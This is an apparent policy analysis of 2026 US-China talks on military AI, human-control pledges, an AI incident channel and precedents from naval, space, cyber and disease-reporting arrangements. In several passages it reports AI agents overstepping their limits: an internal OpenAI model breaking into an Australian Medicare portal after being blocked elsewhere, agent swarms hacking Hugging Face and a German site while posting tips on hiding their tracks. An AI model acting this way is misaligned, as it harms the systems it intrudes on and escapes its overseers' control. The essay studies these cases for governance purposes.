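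Li Chijiang, who led China's delegation in A Coruña, said that weapon systems should always remain under human control. Li also said that China would continue "military intelligentization", its term for building AI into its forces, without entering an arms race.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it did not specify which issues the dialogue would cover. Washington issued no matching statement, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's main achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin.

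The delay ended in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September, when Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of economic policy. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* noted that Xinhua's account of the meeting mentioned AI but not the proposed system. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on chips were not part of the AI talks.

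After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel, each in its own text. According to the White House's version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents". According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), they agreed to establish a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for "AI-related incidents". Neither passage mentions armed forces. On military matters, the two governments separately promised to sign an MOU on crisis communication.

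The White House also reported that the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's text kept "AI". Trump uses the new term for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. For now, then, the two texts cover the same thing. But researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. A later administration could adopt that meaning and claim that a faulty targeting program or an ordinary hacking tool had never been covered.

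### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives three versions of the agreement from that interview: humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Bessent seems to have treated these as one rule, though they would have quite different effects.

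The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military use. It reports the line on AI as one of Xi's remarks, separately from what the two sides agreed, such as drawing up an action plan for the relationship. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported that Xi had said almost the same thing in Washington in September.

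Trump gave his account at a White House briefing, also on 20 November. He said the problem with super intelligence is that "it may be too super", so he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) described this as a new position for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. He gave no details of the guardrails' content or timing and did not connect them with weapons.

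No written statement after the talks included the agreement that Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The presidents probably had a general exchange about human control that Bessent made sound more definite than it was. Xi may have agreed to a military rule that Beijing preferred not to publish, but Beijing had little reason to hide such a promise in November. It had published the nuclear sentence at once in 2024, and in February its delegate in A Coruña willingly discussed human control of weapons in public.

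### What each wording would permit

Three cases show how far the wordings differ. The first is a ship's gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile, as the American navy's Phalanx has done for decades once the crew switches it to automatic. A missile arrives too quickly for anyone to approve each burst. China has similar weapons. In the second case, a general orders an attack and the drones then choose their own targets. In the third, software starts a large attack that no person has ordered.

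| Wording | Gun that fires by itself | Drones that choose targets | Software that starts a large attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lima: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, unless nuclear |
| Bessent: humans involved in any military decision | Forbidden, if taken strictly | Forbidden, if taken strictly | Forbidden |
| Bessent: no autonomy in major military actions | Permitted | Forbidden if the attack is major | Forbidden |
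| Bessent: no major operation launched without a human | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Xi: AI always under human control | Depends on what control means | Depends on what control means | Probably forbidden |

The broadest version, taken strictly, would ban ship defences that both navies rely on, so neither government can mean it that way. It might allow those defences if a person counts as "involved" by switching the gun on. But then it would also allow the drones, because a person launched them, so the broad version would permit nearly everything the narrow one does.

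The narrow version, about launching operations, requires almost nothing of either military, since no general wants software to start a war on its own. Once a commander has approved an operation, the wording would let machines make every later decision in it, including whom to kill. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, asked whether approving the whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has answered. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither has defined "major" or explained how anyone would check compliance.

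Bessent's middle version is stricter than the narrow one because it covers how an action is carried out as well as its launch. It would forbid a large attack in which drones chose their own targets. But a government could avoid the limit by describing a campaign as many small actions, for example by counting strikes on a hundred radar sites as a hundred minor actions instead of one major one.

"Human control" sounds stricter than "involved", and American negotiators have generally treated it that way. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, they have resisted "control" and preferred "judgment", since a commander can use good judgment in releasing a weapon and then have no further control over it. Bessent also spoke of "judgment" in a speech on 10 November, about keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

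China uses the phrase more loosely than it sounds, though. In a 2022 paper for the same UN talks, China listed the features that would make an autonomous weapon unacceptable. The weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started, for example, and able to learn and expand its abilities in ways people did not expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. If everything else counts as under human control, Xi's wording would allow drones that choose their own targets, as long as someone could call them back.

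None of the versions deals with an officer who takes part in a decision without thinking about it. If software proposes eighty targets an hour and one person must approve each, that person has 45 seconds per target, enough to glance at a picture but not to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. Liao said that the PLA wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents, and a slow, careful check works against that goal. American forces also have an incentive to decide faster.

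### The incident channel

The September texts each contain one sentence about the channel. Most of what is known about its purpose comes from Bessent and from press reports before the summit. Bessent said in his 10 November speech that the two sides would alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggested that the warnings could cover rogue AI anywhere in the world, and any act by an autonomous system that the other side might mistake for an attack.

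Recent events explain the interest. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 AI agents from the American company OpenAI, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* called the incident unprecedented. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had got into an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if such agents had reached sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would have convinced the other that it was not under attack. In China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has likewise warned about malfunctions that look deliberate.

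If an American laboratory's AI agents broke into the computers of a Chinese port, the laboratory would probably learn of it first, from its own logs. It would have to tell the US government, and someone there would have to decide that the case was serious enough to raise with China, find the right person in Beijing and send a message. The Chinese official who received the message would have to decide whether to believe it. Neither text settles how any of these steps would work.

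The published texts do not define an incident or set a threshold for one. Bessent spoke in September of threats to national security and in November of serious incidents. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. Including stolen models would be awkward. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, a practice called distillation, and China rejected the charge as groundless. If Washington used the channel for complaints like that, Beijing would have a reason to stop answering.

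Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear when a government would have to send a warning or what the warning would have to include. Each government would have reasons to say little, because a full warning might reveal how capable a model is, how it escaped or which weakness it used.

The public statements do not cover who would staff the new channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but they would not necessarily answer alerts themselves. The two countries already have a presidential line, the Defense Telephone Link, a link for space collisions and the 2016 hotline for hacking, which on paper covers urgent cybersecurity incidents. An intrusion by an AI agent could belong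 on that hotline or on the new channel. If a PLA or American drone fired by mistake, the defence ministries would presumably want to handle it themselves.

The largest gap is that neither September text requires private companies to report evidence, even though they build and run the most advanced American models and would usually have it first. The *Despite trust deficit* article lists the private sector's absence among the reasons to doubt that the alert system would work. Companies also build China's leading models, but Beijing can pressure them more easily.

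A dialogue could fill these gaps if the two governments held it. UDN reported on 21 November that they had confirmed the next round for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade consultations. By early December there were no reports that it had taken place. If the round did not take place, they missed the date given in both of their September texts.

Running AI talks through trade officials has advantages. Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents, while the 2024 Geneva talks, which diplomats led, never resumed. But neither of them commands any forces, so someone else would have to turn a promise about weapons into orders. Using trade officials also ties the AI talks to the trade truce, which expires in January.

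### Are these steps empty?

Trump's own statements are some of the critics' best evidence. Before the September summit, he said that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". Afterward, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open its technology to others, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", days before he promised joint guardrails. On this evidence, the agreements are a way to look responsible without giving anything up. The human-control rule looks worst, because it exists only in Bessent's statements, the weakest of which would allow everything that both militaries already do.

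The same evidence counts less against the channel. Trump has refused to slow American research or hand over a model, but a government can warn a rival about an escaped agent without doing either. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks, though Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Defenders of the steps do not claim that much has been agreed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy write in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but they want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, said that substance would come only once the two sides trusted each other. ABC News reported that, according to Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in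 Beijing, the emphasis on working-level contacts in September suggested an attempt to make stability depend less on the two presidents.

Several Chinese scholars also prefer narrow arrangements to sweeping ones. Xiao calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests parallel exercises, agreed terms and exchanges on how to test models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports sharing incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept rules that the United States had written alone. That could soon become a problem, since Bessent wants the dialogue to cover the testing of advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, argued on 24 November that the two sides should next discuss such testing, including what developers must do before they release a system.

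The critics are right that the human-control rule gives officers in either force nothing to obey until the two governments write it down in the same words. The defenders have a better case for the dialogue and the channel, but it depends on regular meetings. The governments held one round of talks in May 2024 and the next in September 2026, 28 months later, after a change of president in Washington and a trade war. A missed round in November would hurt the defenders' case more than vague wording does, because they never relied on the wording.

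## Which precedents fit military AI, space and cyber rules

Negotiators who want rules for military AI, satellites or hacking can draw on eight earlier arrangements between the United States and China, which had very different results.

| Arrangement | What each side gained | What it had to reveal | Who could see a breach | When relations worsened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gulf of Aden convoys | Safer trade for both; experience far from home for China | Sailing dates | Waiting shipowners, the same day | Coordination continued; drills with the US Navy petered out |
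| Disaster relief exchange | Goodwill, mostly | Almost nothing | Anyone, since the only duty was to turn up | Continued in 2018, lapsed after 2020 |
| Encounter rules for ships and aircraft | Safety for the US; equal status for China | Little | The other crew, at once | Reviews stopped for 20 months; risky intercepts continued |
| Defense Telephone Link | A way to reach Beijing for the US; a way to complain for China | Little | The caller, though refusing a call breaks no rule | Calls failed in 2022 and 2023 |
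| 2015 hacking pledge | Fewer thefts for the US; no sanctions for China | Nothing, until one side published evidence | Intelligence agencies and security firms, often years later | Hacking picked up again; talks lapsed |
| Satellite collision warnings | Less debris for both | Some tracking accuracy | Anyone with good radar | American warnings continued; talks stopped |
| Nuclear laboratory exchanges | Skills for China; a look inside a closed programme for the US | How laboratories work | Only staff inside each site | Ended after the Cox Report |
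| Reactor conversions in Africa | Less weapons-grade uranium to steal | Nothing secret | Inspectors, by checking the cask | Went ahead |

The convoys, the collision warnings and the reactor conversions held up best. In each case both governments still wanted the result while quarrelling about other things. How visible a breach was mattered less than one might expect. Chinese pilots flew dangerously close in full view of American crews, while hacking of American companies, which is much harder to see, fell steeply when Washington threatened sanctions.

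It also helped when one side could carry on alone, as the US military did with its collision warnings. Meetings and telephone calls need both governments to take part, so either can stop them to make a point.

There are only eight cases, and the two governments mostly picked subjects that suited them, so the record is a better guide to rules that are easy to agree on than to hard ones.

### Models for military AI

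The AI incident channel that the two governments announced in September could turn out like the collision warnings or like the hotline. Much depends on whether a warning is useful even when nobody answers it.

The most developed plan copies the MMCA, the regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body and was published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Officials would agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, settle how each side notifies the other, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The defence ministries' existing channels would handle military AI in the physical world,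 such as a drone that hits a ship.

Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in them. The MMCA had an extremely narrow scope, yet Beijing suspended it in 2022 over Taiwan. Whether both sides see value in a dialogue therefore probably matters most, and institutional design cannot create that.

The MMCA offers a tested way to review the evidence about an incident. The IAPS plan would start with definitions, which would also avoid the MMCA's early weakness, the lack of a shared standard for judging an incident. But defining an incident does not establish which acts are forbidden. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement gave its reviewers a list of forbidden acts to judge by, and the IAPS plan has no such list for AI.

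An earlier version of the plan, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, proposed civilian rather than military hosts because political shocks disrupt military contacts most. The US hosts might be the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing AI models. The Chinese hosts might be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. The record only partly supports this reasoning, because Beijing also suspended the civilian cyber working group in 2014, and the civilian dialogue on space stopped meeting after 2016.

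Elmgren and Koh also address a long-standing American worry that China will demand concessions for taking part. They think China cannot do so if both governments fear the same things, and they see signs that the two governments' fears are converging. Xi has talked about "technological loss of control", and Chinese experts were alarmed by Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that found previously unknown software flaws in April 2026. But the two sides may not be alarmed by the same thing. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations to help them fix their systems, but none were Chinese, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Some of the Chinese fear is presumably about what Americans will do with such a model, and an incident channel would not ease that.

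In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues for judging the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control. The dialogue and the channel would not slow either country's AI or change the balance between them, and nobody would enforce or verify anything. Both governments have little interest in limiting AI because they see it as a source of military advantage, but they have some interest in avoiding misreading each other because they worry about AI's part in nuclear decisions. Lonergan's view seems right for now, because arms control needs something to count or inspect, and the only arrangement in the table with inspectors dealt with a cask of uranium, which is a physical object.

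MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose only that technical experts compare ways of testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining and, for now, without red lines. In their account, the 2024 Geneva talks went wrong because Washington sent technical specialists and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted to trade. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, likewise recalls past talks that turned into "energetic airings of grievances". An exchange of methods would be hard to object to, but it would not warn anyone about an AI agent that was out of control. MacCarthy and Schonander allow that the two sides might also promise to contact each other when something urgent happens.

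None of this talk limits what a weapon may do. Proposals from members of a US-China dialogue on AI and national security, which Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, come closer to rules of conduct. In a set of papers that opens with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, suggests a pledge that a person must authorise any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as air intercepts and the shadowing of ships. He also suggests that each side announce exercises that involve drone swarms, which would extend the 2014 memorandum on notifying major military activities.

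The most convincing use of the naval precedent for military AI is a rule that a human must authorise any shot a drone fires during an intercept. Because the rule applies to a specific occasion, nobody would have to argue over whether an operation is "major", as they would under Bessent's version of the human-control rule. The other crew could not see who had authorised a shot, but shots in peacetime encounters are so rare that a single one would set off an inquiry. Both navies would give up little by agreeing, because neither wants a drone to open fire on its own during an intercept. The drafters would have to exempt ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

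Kahl also proposes that both sides promise not to use AI to fake messages on official channels, and that they agree on ways to check that a voice or text is genuine. Convincing imitations of ministers were not a concern with the older hotlines.

### The case for copying disease reporting

An AI agent that escapes its developer's control resembles a disease outbreak more than an encounter between two ships. It starts in one place and can cross borders without anyone ordering it to, and people in the country where it started usually know first. Elmgren and Koh drew on public health for their plan and note that China's 2025 national emergency plan already lists AI security incidents alongside epidemics.

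The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, set rules for reporting disease. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying event. It must then notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on health, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. The WHO may also ask a government to confirm press reports, and each country keeps a contact office that is reachable at any hour.

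These rules supply the threshold and deadline that the naval precedent lacks. But the deadlines have not made governments candid. China concealed SARS for months in 2002 and 2003. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan from a notice on a local health commission's website, before Beijing had notified it. Just as a government that reports an outbreak can expect travel bans, one that reports an escaped AI agent can expect embarrassment and awkward questions about what its companies are building.

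Disease reporting also offers little guidance on handling suspicion, because few governments mistake an outbreak for an attack, while an AI agent inside a government network looks like an attack from the start. Disease reports go to a third party, the WHO, but no such body exists for AI, and the United States left the WHO in January 2026. The two governments could still borrow thresholds and deadlines from disease reporting and review meetings from the MMCA.

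### If the Australian portal had been Chinese

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an internal model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Early on 19 June, Australian time, the model failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and it read internal files and wrote a test file.

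Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails tabled in the Australian parliament to trace what followed the breach, which the government did not detect. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the team emailed an address where the public can send security tips. Agency staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable in his *Press conference* (2026), and OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

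The news reached the top of the government 92 days after the break-in. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, another 29 before it sent the email, and nine while the message passed through the Australian bureaucracy. A perfect hotline could have shortened only those last nine days.

Suppose the agent had been looking up Chinese spending on the same medicines and had broken into a statistics site of the National Healthcare Security Administration, which oversees China's public health insurance.

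Perhaps nobody in China would have noticed either. Chinese technicians who noticed in June would have seen a visitor, probably on American servers, who ran commands, read the settings and left a test file. A human spy who planned to return would do much the same. No government was then known to have suffered a break-in by an AI agent, and Beijing had accused the US National Security Agency of hacking only the year before. Even in Australia, a US ally, a journalist asked Albanese whether a state was behind the breach. An innocent explanation would have been easier to believe by September. On the 17th, China's Ministry of State Security publicised a different case, in which OpenAI agents had taken over a German programmers' website and posted more than 10,000 messages there. But Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reported that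 some of those messages were tips on hiding the agents' tracks, which would have made them look worse.

There is no good answer yet to who should call whom. If China had found the intruder first, its police could have used the 2016 hacking hotline to ask the Department of Homeland Security to trace the address. But a government that thinks it has caught American spies has little reason to tell Washington, and might prefer to watch or expose them. If OpenAI had found it first, the company could have emailed the Chinese agency itself, as it did in Australia. But that would have meant describing an unreleased American model's hacking abilities to a rival government, and OpenAI's lawyers would probably have wanted to ask Washington first. They could have asked the Commerce Department, the State Department, the Treasury or any of several cyber agencies.

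It is also unclear whether the break-in would have justified a call. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. A break-in involving a few internal files and some health statistics falls well short of that. It would qualify under a test copied from the health regulations, since it was unusual and had already crossed a border. This lower threshold seems better here, because a small intrusion into a government network can cause a large quarrel, and small cases give the people on the channel practice.

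As proof, OpenAI could have shown the question it had set, the blocks the agent ran into and the commands it tried. Chinese technicians could have matched those commands against their own server's records. A match would have shown that OpenAI's agent was the intruder but not that nobody had sent it, because an intelligence agency could also use a question about skin medicines as cover. Evidence from other victims would have been more persuasive. OpenAI's agents had also strayed on the sites of three more Australian bodies. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that the research lab Transluce found agents, apparently from OpenAI, crudely trying to hack a US Department of Education site. American spies would have no reason to attack that site. But Transluce could not clearly tie some of the other activity it found to OpenAI, so even a cooperative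 company may not be able to account for everything.

The first notice may also be wrong. OpenAI wrote in an email on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. On 28 September it stated that the model had retrieved some. Australia could treat that as a correction, but Beijing might have concluded that the first notice was a lie.

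Of the precedents, the collision warnings fit best, because the sender holds the tracking data and the recipient can act without replying. The Chinese agency could likewise have closed the hole in its server on the day someone there read the message. The two sides could also adopt the American navy's practice, under the encounter rules, of sending a short report first and a full one later. OpenAI's change of story would have looked ordinary if everyone had expected the first report to be incomplete. The 2015 hacking pledge would not have applied, since no government had knowingly backed the intrusion, but its accompanying guidelines on what a request should contain and how quickly to answer would have been useful.

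In the African reactor conversions, both countries worked under an international agency. A neutral laboratory could similarly compare OpenAI's records with the Chinese server's, so that neither side had to give the other all its records. A conference like SHADE, with other affected countries present, would have let Beijing raise the matter without dealing with Washington alone. The disaster exchange could be a model for a rehearsal in which officials talk through a similar break-in in an invented country. The laboratory exchanges are mainly a warning against sending American specialists to inspect the Chinese server, since someone would eventually accuse them of spying. The Defense Telephone Link would have added very little for a breach that was weeks old.

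None of these precedents would have shortened the first 83 days, when the facts were inside a private company, unread or unsent. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's reporting framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track".

### Satellites that come close

The naval encounter rules would transfer to orbit more easily than to AI. American and Chinese satellites inspect each other, and each government wants to continue these inspections without losing a satellite. The American and Soviet navies were in the same position in 1972. In the South China Sea, by contrast, China wants the other side to leave. The Outer Space Treaty also rules out national claims to space, so neither government can claim that the other is trespassing.

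The United States and China could each promise to give notice before bringing a satellite within 50 kilometres of one of the other's, to answer questions sent to a named address, and not to jam the other satellite, shine lasers at it or rehearse attacks on it.

In low orbit, a rule on close approaches would need a time limit as well as a distance limit. With thousands of satellites in orbit, they constantly cross each other's paths, and one crossing at ten kilometres a second passes through a zone 100 kilometres wide in ten seconds. An inspection satellite has to match its target's orbit, so a limit of, say, ten minutes inside the zone would apply to inspection satellites but to almost none that are just passing.

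Satellites in geostationary orbit, the high belt used for communications and missile warning, approach each other slowly. A satellite circling slightly below the belt moves ahead of those in it each day by about 3π times the difference in height, or about 94 kilometres a day if it is 10 kilometres lower. At that height, an inspector satellite starting 1,000 kilometres behind its target would take about ten days to reach the 50-kilometre zone. Trackers would see the change of orbit well before then, so the two sides could clear up a misunderstanding by email.

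Compliance would be easier to check in space than at sea, where each navy relies on its own video. Several governments and companies track satellites independently and could confirm or refute a complaint. The rule would also work whether a person or a computer was steering a satellite, which matters because nobody can tell from the ground which one is in control.

The rule still faces serious objections. The United States does not publish the orbits of its secret satellites and would not want to announce when they approach other satellites. But a notice need not give a purpose or ask permission, just as the 1972 agreement let ships go on spying. China might want more than notice. Its space station has had to dodge Starlink satellites, so it could ask for zones that others must stay out of, and Washington would see those as a claim to territory. The rule would also do little against a deliberate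 attack, since a weapon like the one China tested in October 2026 might not need to come within 50 kilometres. The rule could still keep an inspection or a malfunction from being mistaken for the start of an attack.

The hardest part may be getting the PLA to participate, since it would operate most of the Chinese satellites such a rule would cover.

### A pledge to leave some networks alone

For cyberspace, the natural test is a pledge much narrower than the UN norms, in which each government promises not to disrupt the other's nuclear command systems or critical infrastructure. The promise on nuclear command systems and the promise on critical infrastructure have very different prospects.

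Both governments have a selfish interest in promising not to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. If China's leaders lost contact with their missiles in a crisis, they might conclude that an attack was coming, so the United States is safer when Chinese command systems work, and the reverse is also true. The promise also requires no exchange of technology. Several members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have proposed versions of it, which differ more than they first appear to.

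The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes two proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, add protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and have both governments agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Kahl would ban any use of AI to interfere with nuclear command systems.

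Sisson's version is the easiest to accept, because a general could still order the attack. But once both governments have promised that only people start such attacks, the victim of a runaway agent has more reason to assume that a person sent it. A human-control pledge therefore needs an incident channel alongside it. Kahl's version avoids this problem but doesn't cover hackers who work without AI. A promise not to disrupt nuclear command systems by any means would be simpler than either.

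The pledge would still have gaps. Neither government will stop spying on the other's nuclear forces, so the pledge could forbid only disruption, and intruders could stay in the networks. The boundary between nuclear and conventional systems is also blurred. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, another member of the dialogue, points out that the same missiles, bombers and satellite links often serve both nuclear and conventional missions. In a war over Taiwan, each side would want to disrupt the other's conventional command and could disrupt its nuclear command by mistake. A published list of protected networks would help, but it would also help spies find them.

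Nobody could verify the pledge from outside. The think tank SIPRI (2026) found official statements so unclear on human control in the two countries' nuclear systems that it had to draw on technical journals, press reports and industry sources. If the pledge had any effect, it would be inside each government. Commanders and their lawyers would have a written reason to refuse an operation, and a breach would be harder to pass off as routine. The 1998 promise not to target missiles at each other was similar, and its value depended on the orders each government gave to carry it out.

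The infrastructure half of the pledge looks much weaker. If it forbade only damage, it would repeat the UN norm, which has not kept Volt Typhoon's hackers out of American networks. If it forbade intrusion, China would be violating it from the day it signed, and the United States might be too. Washington threatened sanctions in 2015 but now seems reluctant to make a similar threat. Without one, a promise about infrastructure would mostly give each side grounds to accuse the other of breaking it.

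### Where the analogies fail

Software is harder to observe than a ship, which a patrol crew can photograph. According to Kahl, the same AI software may run in both military and civilian networks, and even among military drones or satellites an observer can hardly tell which ones use AI. Being open enough to settle the question might expose weaknesses to spies.

Thomas Shugart proposes regulating what uncrewed ships do rather than their software. That approach works badly for a promise that a person made the decision, because a person's involvement leaves no outward sign. Sun wants armed forces to keep systematic records of cases in which a system did something its operators didn't expect. Kahl would have the two sides exchange their testing procedures, but not their code. Both ideas would help a government that wants to explain itself, but a government accused of breaking the promise will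 not convince its accuser with its own records. Outsiders can sometimes find traces, as Transluce did when it pieced together some of the agents' activity from data on the open web.

Officers who report a near-collision at sea work for the government that will complain about it, but private laboratories such as OpenAI own their own records. Godek and Elmgren would put industry representatives in their subgroups. CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with the leading American developers, and an executive order of June 2026 encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain powerful models before release. None of these measures would have caught the Australian case in time, because OpenAI never meant to release the model. Only a legal duty to search for such events, including those involving internal models, and report them quickly would cover a case like that.

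China has less trouble getting answers from its companies, but most Chinese models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander note that users can download and change such models without the developer's knowledge. If somebody in a third country ran a modified Chinese model that broke into an American network, neither Beijing nor the company would have any records to share.

The most common objection concerns speed. Jiang imagines one country's defensive AI responding automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side reading the response as an attack and retaliating before anyone understands what happened. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, which governments could at least use to say that an operation was unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman's objection to hotlines is that Chinese officials wait for their leaders before answering, and that delay would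 be a bigger problem in an incident moving this fast.

Freeman is probably right about the calls, but the encounter rules work without them because they restrain each captain beforehand. The equivalent for networks would be a rule that automated defences may block or isolate an intruder but may not strike back outside their own network until a person approves it. Either government could adopt this rule alone, and it would still slow escalation. Its generals might object that an enemy would exploit the delay. The Australian case offers some reassurance, since people caused every delay in it, but one harmless intrusion cannot show how fast a harmful one would move.

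The last difficulty is that too many agencies claim a role. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap between expertise and authority in both capitals. In Washington, CAISI knows the most about testing models but cannot order a company to do anything. The White House pushed out CAISI's new leader after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the agency to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. In Beijing, the foreign ministry may conduct the talks, but it cannot direct the security services, the PLA or the economic planners. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is a network of institutes that does not itself test models.

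Other arrangements have handled this by designating a specific office as the contact. Washington's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notices with Moscow, has a director from the State Department and a deputy from the armed forces. Elmgren and Koh suggest the same pairing for AI, with the deputy coming from CAISI. In China, they favor the Cyberspace Administration because it has technical staff and is close to the top leadership, and they hope warnings could reach those staff without first going up the political chain. A junior officer there might still be wary of answering, but for an incident like the Australian one, acknowledging receipt might be enough.
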